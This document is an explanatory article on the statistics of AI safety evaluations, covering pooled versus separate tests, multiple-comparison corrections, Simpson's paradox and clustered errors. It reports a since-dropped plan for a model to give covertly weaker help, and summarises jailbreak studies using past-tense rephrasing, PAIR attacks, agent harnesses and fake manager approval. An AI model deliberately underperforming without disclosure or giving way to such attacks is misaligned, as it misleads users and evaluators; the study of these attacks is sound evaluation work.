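# Pooling AI safety evaluations and the risk of missing changes in model behaviour

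## What a safety check assumes about stable behaviour

A safety check on an AI model relies on a sample of its responses. Evaluators, who may work for the developer, a government institute or an outside company, write requests that the model should handle carefully and collect its responses. A grader (a person, a program or another language model) then decides whether each response counts as a violation, for instance by giving usable help with a weapon. The violation rate is the share of responses that count as violations.

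The prompts in a safety check matter mainly as a sample of the far larger number of requests that users will send over the following months. Developers publish the result as a description of the product.

The *System Card* (2026), the US developer Anthropic's safety document for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, contains a typical example. Anthropic tested harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, and measured the share of responses that did not help with the harm. Fable 5 scored 96.94%, give or take 0.21 points, so its violation rate was about 3%. That single score covers up to 112 combinations of policy area and language.

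Anyone who applies the 3% to a particular user next month assumes that contexts resemble one another and that the system behind the product's name hasn't changed since the test. A context is any setting in which evaluators measure behaviour, such as a type of prompt, a language, a set of tools or a group of users. If the model handles Hindi much worse than English, 3% is wrong for speakers of both. A small margin of error doesn't support either assumption, because the margin shrinks with more runs whether or not the assumptions hold. Anthropic acknowledges that the system can change, and calls its Fable 5 figures a "point-in-time snapshot" because it updates system prompts and filters on a different schedule from its models.

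### What can change

Users interact with a served system, meaning everything that produces the answers they get, rather than just "the model" that people talk about testing. The system includes the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. A developer can change them by training further, or by quantization, which stores them at lower precision to save money. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, also list the tokenizer (which cuts text into pieces the model can process), the software that runs the model, caching, routing between machines, and the hardware. Any of these can change while the service keeps passing its routine checks for uptime and speed. They warn that earlier safety validation may no longer apply after such a change.

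The system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's message, can change a model's safety score. Fable 5's 96.94% came from tests with no system prompt, run through the API, the interface that programmers use. With the prompt written for Anthropic's consumer site, claude.ai, it scored 98.51%, which is roughly half the violation rate. In long conversations that tested child safety, Fable 5 behaved appropriately 88% of the time without the claude.ai prompt and 96% with it, but an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, went from 92% down to 85%. (The margins of error on the Sonnet figures just touch, so the drop could be partly luck.) System prompts are also easy to alter. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which a modified prompt reached users of the chatbot Grok on X.

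Reasoning effort is another setting, since many models can reason for longer or shorter periods before they answer, or not at all. Anthropic's results for its Opus and Sonnet models average runs with reasoning on and off, while its results for Fable 5 come only from runs with reasoning on. Comparing Fable 5 with the other models therefore means comparing results from one setting with an average across settings.

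A deployed system also includes filters, which are separate programs that screen requests or responses, and routing rules, which decide which model answers. Both can change overnight without any change to the weights.

The grader can also change a violation rate when the served system stays the same. If evaluators replace a strict grader with a lenient one, the rate falls although the model has not improved. Even a constant grader may be stricter in some areas than in others, which is why Anthropic advises against comparing its scores for long conversations across risk categories.

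The overall violation rate also depends on what users ask. Suppose a served system commits violations on 1% of general questions and 10% of medical ones. If medical questions make up 5% of traffic, the overall rate is 1.45%. If their share grows to 20%, the rate nearly doubles, to 2.8%, even though the system answers each kind of question as it did before. This matters to whoever is responsible for the product, since more harm is reaching users, but it is not drift, which is a real change over time in how the served system behaves on the same kind of input. To detect drift, evaluators have to hold the inputs fixed, and they don't always do so between releases. For the June 2026 tests, Anthropic rewrote its prompts about violence to put more weight on planning and logistics, and it cautioned that scores for older models might therefore differ from those in earlier system cards.

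### One name, two models

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, shows that product names and models don't always match one to one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, mainly defenders of critical software. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a filter catches a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

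The response to a flag also depends on how the user reached the model. Anthropic's apps switch to Opus 4.8 automatically. The API returns a refusal with a stated reason by default, but programmers can turn on the fallback. A request to "Fable 5" could therefore return an answer from Fable 5, an answer from Opus 4.8, or no answer.

Independent testers encountered fallbacks immediately. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, recorded them in about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, which counts sessions rather than tasks, and a benchmark full of graduate-level science triggers a biology filter more often than ordinary users do. The share of "Fable 5" responses that came from Opus 4.8 therefore depended on who was asking and what they asked.

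The filters' apparent effect also depended on which score testers looked at. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once accepting the answers from Opus 4.8 and once counting every refusal as a failure. The company's overall index hardly moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Anyone who read only the index would have concluded that the filters made no practical difference. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The published composite of 22.0% did not show this difference.

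Averaging can hide a large effect in one area in safety scores, just as it can in those capability scores. In Anthropic's harmful-request test, Mythos 5, without the filters, scored 97.09%, and Fable 5, with them, scored 96.94%. The gap is smaller than either margin of error, so the overall rate, computed over sixteen areas, shows no detectable effect from the filters. Yet Anthropic reports that the same filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks.

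The served system then changed again under the same name. On June 12 Anthropic suspended both models after the US government placed export controls on them, and Fable 5 came back on July 1 with an extra filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that the new filter would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The evaluation company Mercor reran its tests, and its *Fable 5 is back* reported a score of 54.8% on its software engineering benchmark, roughly 10 points below June. Results on professional-services tasks were essentially unchanged, so of the two June scores, only the one for software work was out of date by July.

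None of this was a silent change, meaning one that users are not told about and that keeps the model's name the same. Anthropic announced the new filter, and users saw a notice when it diverted them. An earlier plan, described in the original system card, came closer to a silent change. Fable 5 would deliberately give less effective help with requests about building frontier AI models, and users would not see the intervention. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, records that Anthropic dropped this plan within 48 hours of a hostile reaction and switched to visible fallback. Under the original plan, an outside tester looking only at the answers could have mistaken the deliberately weaker help for a limit of the model.

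Fable 5.1, which succeeded Fable 5 in September 2026, also used fallbacks, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports the same pattern. Counting tasks that relied on a fallback as failures lowered the overall index by about one point, from 67.87% to 66.85%. On one benchmark, SRE Bench, where 195 of 262 tasks had used a fallback, it lowered the score from 22.90% to 10.69%.

### Why identical requests get different answers

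A served system that has not changed will often give two different answers to the same request. Evaluators have to be able to tell this random variation between runs apart from drift.

Much of it is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a score z to every candidate token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one at random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. The probability of token i is

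P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all candidates. Imagine that an answer hangs on its first token, that one candidate begins a refusal and one begins to comply, and that the refusal scores 2 points higher. At a temperature of 1 the model complies 12% of the time. At 0.5 it complies about 2% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero it always refuses. The weights are identical in all three cases. A violation rate is therefore partly a fact about a setting, and a check that sends each prompt only once learns little about how a borderline prompt usually turns out.

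The rest of the variation is accidental, and a temperature of zero doesn't remove it. Servers process many users' requests together in batches. Computers round their arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can change with the size of the batch. The scores for one person's request therefore shift very slightly depending on how many other people are using the service. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which calls this varying load the primary reason nearly all such services give inconsistent answers. Successive requests may also go to different processors. When two tokens are almost tied, these small shifts can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards.

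For two weeks in August 2025, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and recorded the probabilities returned for the first token of the reply. These fluctuated around a steady average. Drift would be a change in that average. Leshin and colleagues concede that the distinction between fluctuation and drift can blur in practice, because a provider that keeps shuffling requests between dissimilar machines may look more like a service that is always somewhat unstable than a stable one that occasionally changes.

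### Pooling, and what it trades away

Single runs are noisy, so evaluators want many of them, and the easiest way to get many is to combine existing results. Pooling combines results from several contexts, periods or versions as if they shared one underlying rate, while separate estimation judges each one from its own data alone.

A hypothetical safety check has ten contexts with 200 runs in each, and the violation rate has long been 2% in every context. The evaluator expects about 40 violations in the pool of 2,000 runs and about 4 in each context. She wants a warning if the rate rises, but few false alarms, which are warnings given when nothing has changed. She therefore sets thresholds of 52 violations for the pool and 8 for a single context. If nothing has changed, chance alone will reach each threshold no more than about 5% of the time.

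Suppose the violation rate in one context jumps from 2% to 8%. The expected total in the pool rises only from 40 to 52, and the pooled test detects the change about half the time. The probability of detecting a real change of a given size is called the test's power. In the affected context alone, the expected number of violations rises from 4 to 16, and a test on that context has a power of about 99%. But the evaluator doesn't know which context to watch, so she has to run all ten tests, and the chance that at least one gives a false alarm in a round where nothing has changed is about 40%.

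If behaviour instead gets slightly worse in every context, from 2% to 3%, the pooled test has the advantage. It detects the change 87% of the time, while the test on any one context detects it about 25% of the time. At least one of ten separate tests would raise an alarm more often than that, but this also happens in 40% of rounds where nothing has changed, so an alarm from them is weaker evidence of a change.

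Partial pooling is one compromise. The estimate for each context also draws on data from the others, to the extent that the contexts seem alike. An evaluator still has to judge when pooling improves a safety estimate and when it hides a change that matters. In the hypothetical check, that depended on whether the deterioration was spread across all ten contexts or confined to one, and the evaluator had to choose her test before she knew which.

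## What pooling gains and what it hides, in numbers

In the ten-context check, the separate tests gave a false alarm in 40% of the rounds in which nothing had changed, so it wasn't quite fair to compare their power with that of the pooled test. A larger example fixes this by allowing a false alarm in at most 5% of rounds. An evaluator collects 200 runs in each of 20 contexts, 4,000 in all, and knows from long experience that the violation rate is 1% in every context.

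In Case A, one context rises from 1% to 6% and the other 19 stay where they were. In Case B, every context rises from 1% to 1.5%.

### Setting the thresholds

If each run independently has a probability p of being a violation, the chance of exactly k violations in n runs follows the binomial formula:

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The probability of reaching a given count is the sum of these chances for that count and every higher one. The evaluator cares only about increases, so she sets the threshold at the lowest count that an unchanged system would reach no more than 5% of the time.

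In the pooled test, an unchanged system produces an average of 40 violations in 4,000 runs. The probability of 51 or more is 5.2%, which is slightly too high, and the probability of 52 or more is 3.8%, so the threshold is 52.

The 20 separate tests have to share the 5% false-alarm rate. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides it equally, so each test has a rate of 0.05 / 20, or 0.25%. An unchanged context produces 2 violations on average in 200 runs. The probability of 7 or more is 0.43%, and the probability of 8 or more is 0.10%, so the threshold in each context is 8. With that threshold, the chance that at least one of the 20 tests gives a false alarm is 2.0%.

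In Case A, the expected total is 50 violations, with 38 from the 19 unchanged contexts and 12 from the bad one. That is a pooled rate of 1.25%, and the actual total reaches 52 in only 41% of rounds. The bad context reaches 8 violations in about 92% of rounds. In Case B, the expected total is 60, and the actual total reaches 52 in 87% of rounds. But each context has an expected count of only 3 and reaches 8 with probability 1.1%. The chance that at least one of the 20 contexts reaches 8 is 1 − (1 − 0.011)²⁰, or about 20%.

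| Chance of an alarm | Pooled test (52 of 4,000) | Separate tests (8 of 200 in any context) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Case A: one context at 6% | 41% | 92% |
| Case B: all contexts at 1.5% | 87% | 20% |

In Case A, the pooled test would need about 10,500 runs to reach 80% power. The separate tests exceed that power with 4,000 runs and also show which context got worse.

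These figures hold only if the evaluator knows the baseline exactly. If the evaluator had estimated it from one earlier round of 4,000 runs, the noise in that round would cut the pooled test's power to about 64% in Case B and 28% in Case A. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a comparable figure of about 3,700 prompts per model to detect, with 80% power, the difference between one model with a 1% violation rate and another with a 0.5% rate.

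### Why the correction matters, and what it costs

Without the correction, each separate test could use the full 5%. The threshold would drop to 6 violations, and at least one context would give a false alarm in 28% of unchanged rounds. Anyone who looks through a table of 20 rates and picks out the worst is running 20 tests, whether or not they calculate anything. (Repeating a test every week adds another layer of the same problem.)

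Two alternatives to Bonferroni's rule use p-values. A context's p-value is the probability that it would produce a count at least as high as the observed one if nothing had changed. Holm's procedure compares the smallest of 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, flagging contexts until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It flags at least one context exactly when Bonferroni's rule does, so it is no better at detecting that something has changed, but it can flag more of the affected contexts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more permissive. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/20, and flags the contexts with the k smallest p-values. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged contexts, which suits an evaluator who plans to investigate each one.

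Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, shows how much correcting for multiple comparisons can change published results. He applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs of nine models, using their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Because he had only the overall scores, he had to treat the models' answers as independent. A question-by-question comparison might have found some of those three gaps significant.

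Corrections can also be too strict. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against the Bonferroni correction when comparisons share test items, because their results are correlated and the correction allows for more independent chances of a false positive than there are. If the 20 contexts were 20 translations of the same prompts, the evaluator could probably use a lower threshold. Omitting statistics is a more common problem than overcorrecting, though. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

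### When a test finds no violations

Some kinds of violation are so rare that a whole round contains none. The true rate may still be above zero, and the evaluator can ask how high it could be. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for medical researchers in 1983. Kaur applies it to the sizes of existing AI safety benchmarks. The upper bound on the violation rate is 0.57% after no violations in 520 prompts, and 0.14% after none in 2,100.

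No violations in 4,000 runs gives an upper limit of 0.075%, while none in the 200 runs of a single context gives 1.5%. The pooled limit is correct for the average rate over the 20 contexts even if their rates differ, because for a given average, uneven rates make a round with no violations less likely. It applies to each context only if all 20 have the same rate. Suppose one context has a rate of 1.5% and the other 19 never produce a violation. The average is then 0.075%, and a round with no violations still happens about 5% of the time. The worst context's rate can therefore be 20 times the pooled limit, and the pooled count cannot reveal it. To establish a limit of 0.075% for every context from its own data, the evaluator would need about 4,000 runs in each, or 80,000 in total.

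Kaur also asks how often a bad system would pass. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 299 prompts with no failures if the true failure rate is 1%, and nearly 3,000 if it is 0.1%. A pool of 4,000 is large enough in both cases, but a context with 200 runs is too small in either. It would show no failures 13% of the time at a true rate of 1%, and 82% of the time at 0.1%.

Still, Kaur argues against dismissing clean results. Finding no violations is evidence of safety when the rates being considered are high enough that the test should have found some. When a 520-prompt test compares a violation rate of 1% with one of 0.5%, a clean result is stronger evidence for the lower rate than a single violation would be for the higher one. This reverses at rates below about 0.13%. But a clean result is weak evidence about requests that the test hardly samples. If a context supplies two of 4,000 test prompts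 and half of real traffic, a clean result is compatible with almost any violation rate in that context.

### When the mix of requests changes

So far, every round has included 200 runs from each context. An evaluator who samples from real traffic instead gets whatever mix users send that month. A change in that mix can move the overall rate even if the model behaves the same in each context, as with the medical questions earlier.

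Suppose ten contexts have a rate of 0.4% and the other ten have a rate of 1.6%. With 200 runs per context, the pooled rate is again 1%. The table shows two later rounds, still with 4,000 runs each.

| Round | Runs in each low-rate context | Runs in each high-rate context | Rates | Expected violations | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 200 | 0.4% and 1.6% | 40 | 1.00% |
| More difficult requests, same behaviour | 100 | 300 | 0.4% and 1.6% | 52 | 1.30% |
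| Fewer difficult requests, worse behaviour | 300 | 100 | 0.5% and 2.0% | 35 | 0.88% |

In the second round, the pooled test raises an alarm about half the time, although no context has changed. The third round is more worrying because the pooled rate has gone down even though every context has become a quarter worse.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. The textbook case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. *Explaining the "Why" (2026)* gives figures for the six largest departments. Across all six, 30% of women who applied got in, a rate about 14 percentage points lower than men's. Yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. Their overall rate was lower because more of them had applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

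The usual remedy is to calculate each context's rate separately and average the rates with the same weights every time, regardless of traffic. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test similarly compares each context with itself across two periods and then adds up the differences. Either method would show the third round as a deterioration.

Keeping the task weights fixed doesn't make every pooled statistic reliable. Developers often judge a monitor, a score meant to flag bad answers, by its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, reanalysed 11,019 saved answers from one language model on four tasks, along with 35 methods of scoring how likely each answer was to be wrong. They found 66 comparisons in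 which one method beat another on every task but lost to it on some mix of the four, even though both methods faced the same mix. This reversal, which is impossible with simple rates, happens because the pooled AUROC also compares bad answers from one task with good answers from another, so a method does worse if its scores run higher on some tasks than on others. Putting each method's scores on a common scale across tasks removed all 66 reversals. Movahhedrad and colleagues don't claim that such reversals are common or that the mixes that produce them are realistic.

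### Changes that cancel

Even with a constant mix, a pooled rate can stay the same while behaviour changes a great deal. In the example with a 1% rate everywhere, an update could raise the rate in one context to 6% and eliminate violations in five others. The expected total is still 40 violations, with 12 from the bad context, none from the five and 28 from the remaining 14. The pooled test raises an alarm less than 4% of the time, no more often than if nothing had changed. The separate tests still find the bad context 92% of the time.

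Five contexts must improve to hide one that gets worse, because a violation rate of 1% can fall by at most one percentage point. Where violations are common, an improvement in one context can hide an equally large deterioration in another. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured this kind of cancellation between individual test questions.

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small language models to avoid gender bias, then tested them for other social biases on a large set of multiple-choice questions. Half the questions give enough information to answer. The other half don't, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks a person is relying on a stereotype. Across both halves combined, accuracy rose in all three models for every kind of bias the training hadn't targeted. But on the questions without enough information,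 accuracy on physical appearance fell in all three (p < 0.001 each time). Those drops would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 30 comparisons of this type, though a smaller drop on disability in one model would not.

Paraschou and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox. Strictly, it is cancellation, because the mix of questions was half and half both before and after training, and gains on the answerable questions outweighed losses on the others. Fixed weights prevent Simpson's paradox but not cancellation. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test doesn't solve the problem either, because it adds rises and falls together. Cancellation shows up only when evaluators look at the contexts separately or add up the sizes of the changes regardless of direction.

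### Runs that resemble each other

All the calculations so far treat each run as an independent draw, but real test prompts come in groups of similar prompts. If an evaluator fills a context with 200 rewordings of one template, and that template tends to provoke violations, many of the 200 runs will produce violations for the same reason.

The intraclass correlation, r, measures this. It is 0 when two runs from the same context are no more alike than two from different contexts, and 1 when all runs in a context come out the same. With m runs in each context, the variance of the pooled rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

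design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With m = 200 and r = 0.05, the design effect is 10.95, so the 4,000 runs carry as much information as about 365 independent ones. The margin of error on an estimate of 1% grows from 0.3 percentage points to a full point. When violations are rare, even a correlation of 0.05 means that their rates differ greatly between contexts. Three contexts with rates around 6.5% and 17 with rates near zero would produce roughly this correlation.

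Extra runs in the same contexts hardly help. Doubling the runs to 400 per context raises the effective number from 365 to 382, and adding more can never raise it past 400 (20 / 0.05). Spreading the original 4,000 runs over 40 contexts instead of 20 would raise it to about 670.

Correlation also makes the thresholds unreliable. Suppose the evaluator writes one new template per context for every round, and templates differ enough to give r = 0.05. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model for such data, the pooled count reaches 52 in about a quarter of rounds even though the system hasn't changed. In most rounds, at least one context reaches 8. Reusing the same prompts avoids this, since a difficult template is then difficult in every round.

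Correlations in real data vary widely. *Who Gets Named (2026)*, a study of which people AI models name in their answers, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation (2026)* compared pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and grouped the questions by subject. The median correlation was only 0.001, but each subject had about 859 questions, so even a small correlation can matter. For one pair of models, whose gap came mainly from a few subjects, the design effect was 31.5.

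Statisticians had dealt with grouped data like this for decades before AI evaluators paid much attention. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought over the clustered standard error from the social sciences. It starts with the ordinary standard error, SE, and adds a term for every pair of results in the same cluster:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

Here n is the number of questions, s is the score on a question, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all pairs of different questions within each cluster, counted in both orders. If two questions from one cluster tend to score both above or both below the average, the product of their differences from it is positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered error 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring that gives a design effect of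 about 9, so the questions gave about as much precision as roughly 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages and 1.10 on another reading test.

The evaluator needs this adjustment if the 20 contexts stand for a wider set that she didn't test, but not if they are the only ones she cares about, because differences between them are then not a source of error. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both cases. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two versions of the prompt. Treating all of a model's runs as one sample gave a margin of error about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for those 99. About 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct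 margin for new problems by only 14% for the typical model. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, 0.3, and more random settings would give repetition more variation to average out.

Kaur advises against putting the effective number of runs into the zero-violation formula to get exact limits. Exact limits assume a whole number of independent trials, and the effective number here is 365.3. A beta-binomial model handles the clustering directly. Kaur also gives an example of a published figure that can't be corrected afterwards. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. It had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses, so outsiders can't work out what share of the responses were bad.

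### Adding up the evidence or taking the largest

The pooled test is a sum test, which adds up evidence from all contexts. The corrected separate tests amount to a maximum test, because only the worst context determines whether they raise an alarm. Cases A and B differ in both total harm and how widely it is spread, so the next table holds total harm constant. It always adds 20 expected violations to the original 40 and divides those 20 equally among the affected contexts.

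| Contexts affected | New rate in each | Pooled test | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 87% | over 99% |
| 2 | 6% | 87% | 99% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 87% | 87% |
| 10 | 2% | 87% | 40% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 87% | 20% |

The pooled test's power doesn't depend on which contexts the violations fall in. The separate tests lose power as the change spreads across more contexts, and at four contexts the two approaches have equal power.

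Theory for large numbers of contexts gives a similar boundary. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares analysis of variance, which adds up squared deviations, with tests based on the largest deviation. With N possible effects, adding up is essentially the best method when at least about √N of them are real, and using the largest deviation is best when no more than about the fourth root of N are. For N = 20, these thresholds are 4.5 and 2.1. The agreement with the table is partly luck, because the results are for very large N and the crossing point also depends on the size of the change.

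Between those two limits, both methods can miss a change that is visible in the data. Suppose three contexts have 7 violations each and the other 17 have 30 between them. Neither test detects the change, because the total of 51 is one short of the pooled threshold and no context reaches the single-context threshold of 8. But if no context had changed, the chance that three or more of the 20 would reach 7 violations is less than 1 in 10,000.

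Higher criticism is a method for detecting this kind of pattern. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace it to a story the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests came out significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey suggested testing whether the number of significant results is surprisingly high. The psychologist would have needed about 20.

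Tukey used only the 5% level. Donoho and Jin try many levels and keep the most striking result. They sort the p-values of N tests from smallest to largest, write p₍ᵢ₎ for the ith, and calculate

HC = max over i of √N × (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √[ p₍ᵢ₎ (1 − p₍ᵢ₎) ]

In the example where three contexts have 7 violations each, each of the three has a p-value of 0.0043. By chance, about 0.4% of contexts should have p-values that low, but 15% do, so the statistic is about 10.

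Donoho and Jin proved that, as N grows, higher criticism succeeds whenever any test could, without needing to know how many effects there are or how strong they are. The maximum test matches it only when affected cases are very rare, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does no better than the maximum test at this task. Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values, fails when fewer than about √N cases have changed. Donoho and Jin's main results concern normally distributed data, and counts of rare violations are not normally distributed, but Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, extended the guarantee to a much wider range of distributions.

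Twenty contexts is far fewer than these theorems describe. Donoho and Jin's simulation had a million tests, and they left open how well the theory works in small samples. A single very small p-value can also push the statistic up by chance. To prevent this, they ignore p-values below 1/N, but with 20 contexts that excludes everything below 0.05, including the three contexts that mattered. An evaluator with so few contexts can instead simulate thousands of rounds in which the model's behaviour hasn't changed and see how high the statistic usually goes.

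A simpler precaution is to run both the pooled and the separate tests and split the 5% false-alarm allowance equally between them. The pooled threshold rises from 52 to 54. The separate threshold stays at 8, because an unchanged context reaches 8 so rarely that it already meets the stricter standard. The combined check gives a false alarm in at most 4% of rounds, and it detects Case A at least 92% of the time and Case B about 80% of the time. Compared with choosing the right test in advance, it loses about 7 percentage points of power in Case B and none in Case A.

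The 5% doesn't have to be split equally between the pooled test and the separate tests. A change to the model's weights could make behaviour slightly worse everywhere, which is a reason to give the pooled test a larger share. A new filter aimed at one subject is more likely to have a narrow effect, as Fable 5's did on software tasks in July. After an update like that, most of the 5% should go to the separate tests.

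## Combining results across prompts and settings

The evaluator with 20 contexts had an advantage because every context started from the same 1% violation rate, which is rare in practice. A model may refuse weapons requests more reliably than self-harm requests every month, without any change in its behaviour. So the evaluator needs to know how much the contexts differ before she combines results.

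### Measuring how much contexts differ

Observed rates usually spread out more than true rates do, because chance adds scatter of its own. If the true rate is 1% in all 20 contexts, a round with 200 runs in each will typically include a few contexts with no violations and perhaps one with five. What matters is the between-context variance, which is the variance of the true rates and which statisticians write as τ². A simple estimate takes the variance of the observed rates, s², and subtracts the part that chance would produce anyway:

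τ² ≈ s² − p̄(1 − p̄) / n

Here p̄ is the average rate and n is the number of runs in each context. The square root, τ, is easier to interpret because it is in percentage points. If the average is 1% and τ is 0.5 points, about 95% of contexts will have true rates between 0.3% and 2.2%. (Dividing τ² by p̄(1 − p̄) gives the intraclass correlation from the earlier calculations. It is only 0.0025 here.)

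The usual test of whether contexts differ at all is Cochran's Q, which the statistician William Cochran developed for combining experiments. It compares each context's distance from the average with the distance that chance would produce:

Q = Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² / [p̄(1 − p̄) / n]

If all 20 contexts share one rate, Q averages about 19 and exceeds 30.1 in roughly 5% of rounds. In a round with 12 violations in one context and 2 in each of the others, Q is 38.5, so the test correctly rejects a common rate.

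Q is much less useful when data are few. Suppose the true τ is 0.5 points. With 200 runs per context, Q exceeds its threshold in fewer than half of all rounds. With 50 runs per context, it does so in roughly one round in ten, hardly more often than if the contexts were identical. An evaluator who pools because Q was not significant may have collected too little data to detect a difference. With very large samples, Q is significant even when the differences are too small to matter. The threshold is also only approximate when each context has just a couple of violations, so simulating it is safer than using a printed table. The size of τ, reported with its uncertainty, is therefore a better guide than whether Q exceeds its threshold.

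### How far apart real contexts are

Published safety results contain differences far larger than half a percentage point. Some of the largest come from changing the agent harness, the software that gives a language model its instructions and tools and decides when to call it again. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) ran four OpenAI models in five harnesses built for scientific research. They did not change the models' weights, so any change in behaviour came from the harness.

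The test used 50 requests for ways to make a chemical compound more harmful. Lee and colleagues sent each request three times and counted it as an attack success if at least one answer gave harmful help. The table shows how many percentage points each harness added to the success rate when the team sent the requests as written, without trying to trick the model.

| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
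|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 2% of the requests without a harness and on 72% inside DrugAgent. The average change across all 20 combinations is 9.5 points, which describes few of them well. Fourteen combinations changed by 4 points or less, and DrugAgent alone accounts for about 70% of the total change.

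When Lee and colleagues rephrased the requests in the past tense, a known trick for getting around refusals, the average change was only 3.4 points, but individual changes ranged from a 16-point fall to a 42-point rise. CACTUS made all four models safer against this trick, while DrugAgent made GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 much less safe.

A model that responds to direct requests similarly in every harness may still respond differently to an attack. GPT-6-Luna barely changed on direct requests, so an evaluator who saw only those could reasonably have pooled its results. But Lee and colleagues also used PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites a request after seeing how the model responded. PAIR succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-6-Luna without a harness and on 8% to 30% with one. For GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%.

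Small differences in this study deserve little weight, since two percentage points is a single request out of 50. GPT-5.5 also graded all the answers, including its own, and Lee and colleagues ran the PAIR attack only once. They don't know which part of a harness causes the change. Still, several harnesses produced a jump from one request to ten or more out of 50, which is hard to attribute to chance.

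The length of a conversation matters too. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents with tools, in 35 scenarios from areas such as finance and software operations. Another language model played the user. In hostile scenarios it adapted each message to the agent's last reply, for instance by claiming that a manager had already given approval. Asif and colleagues varied the number of turns allowed and measured how often the agent did something that the scenario's rules prohibited.

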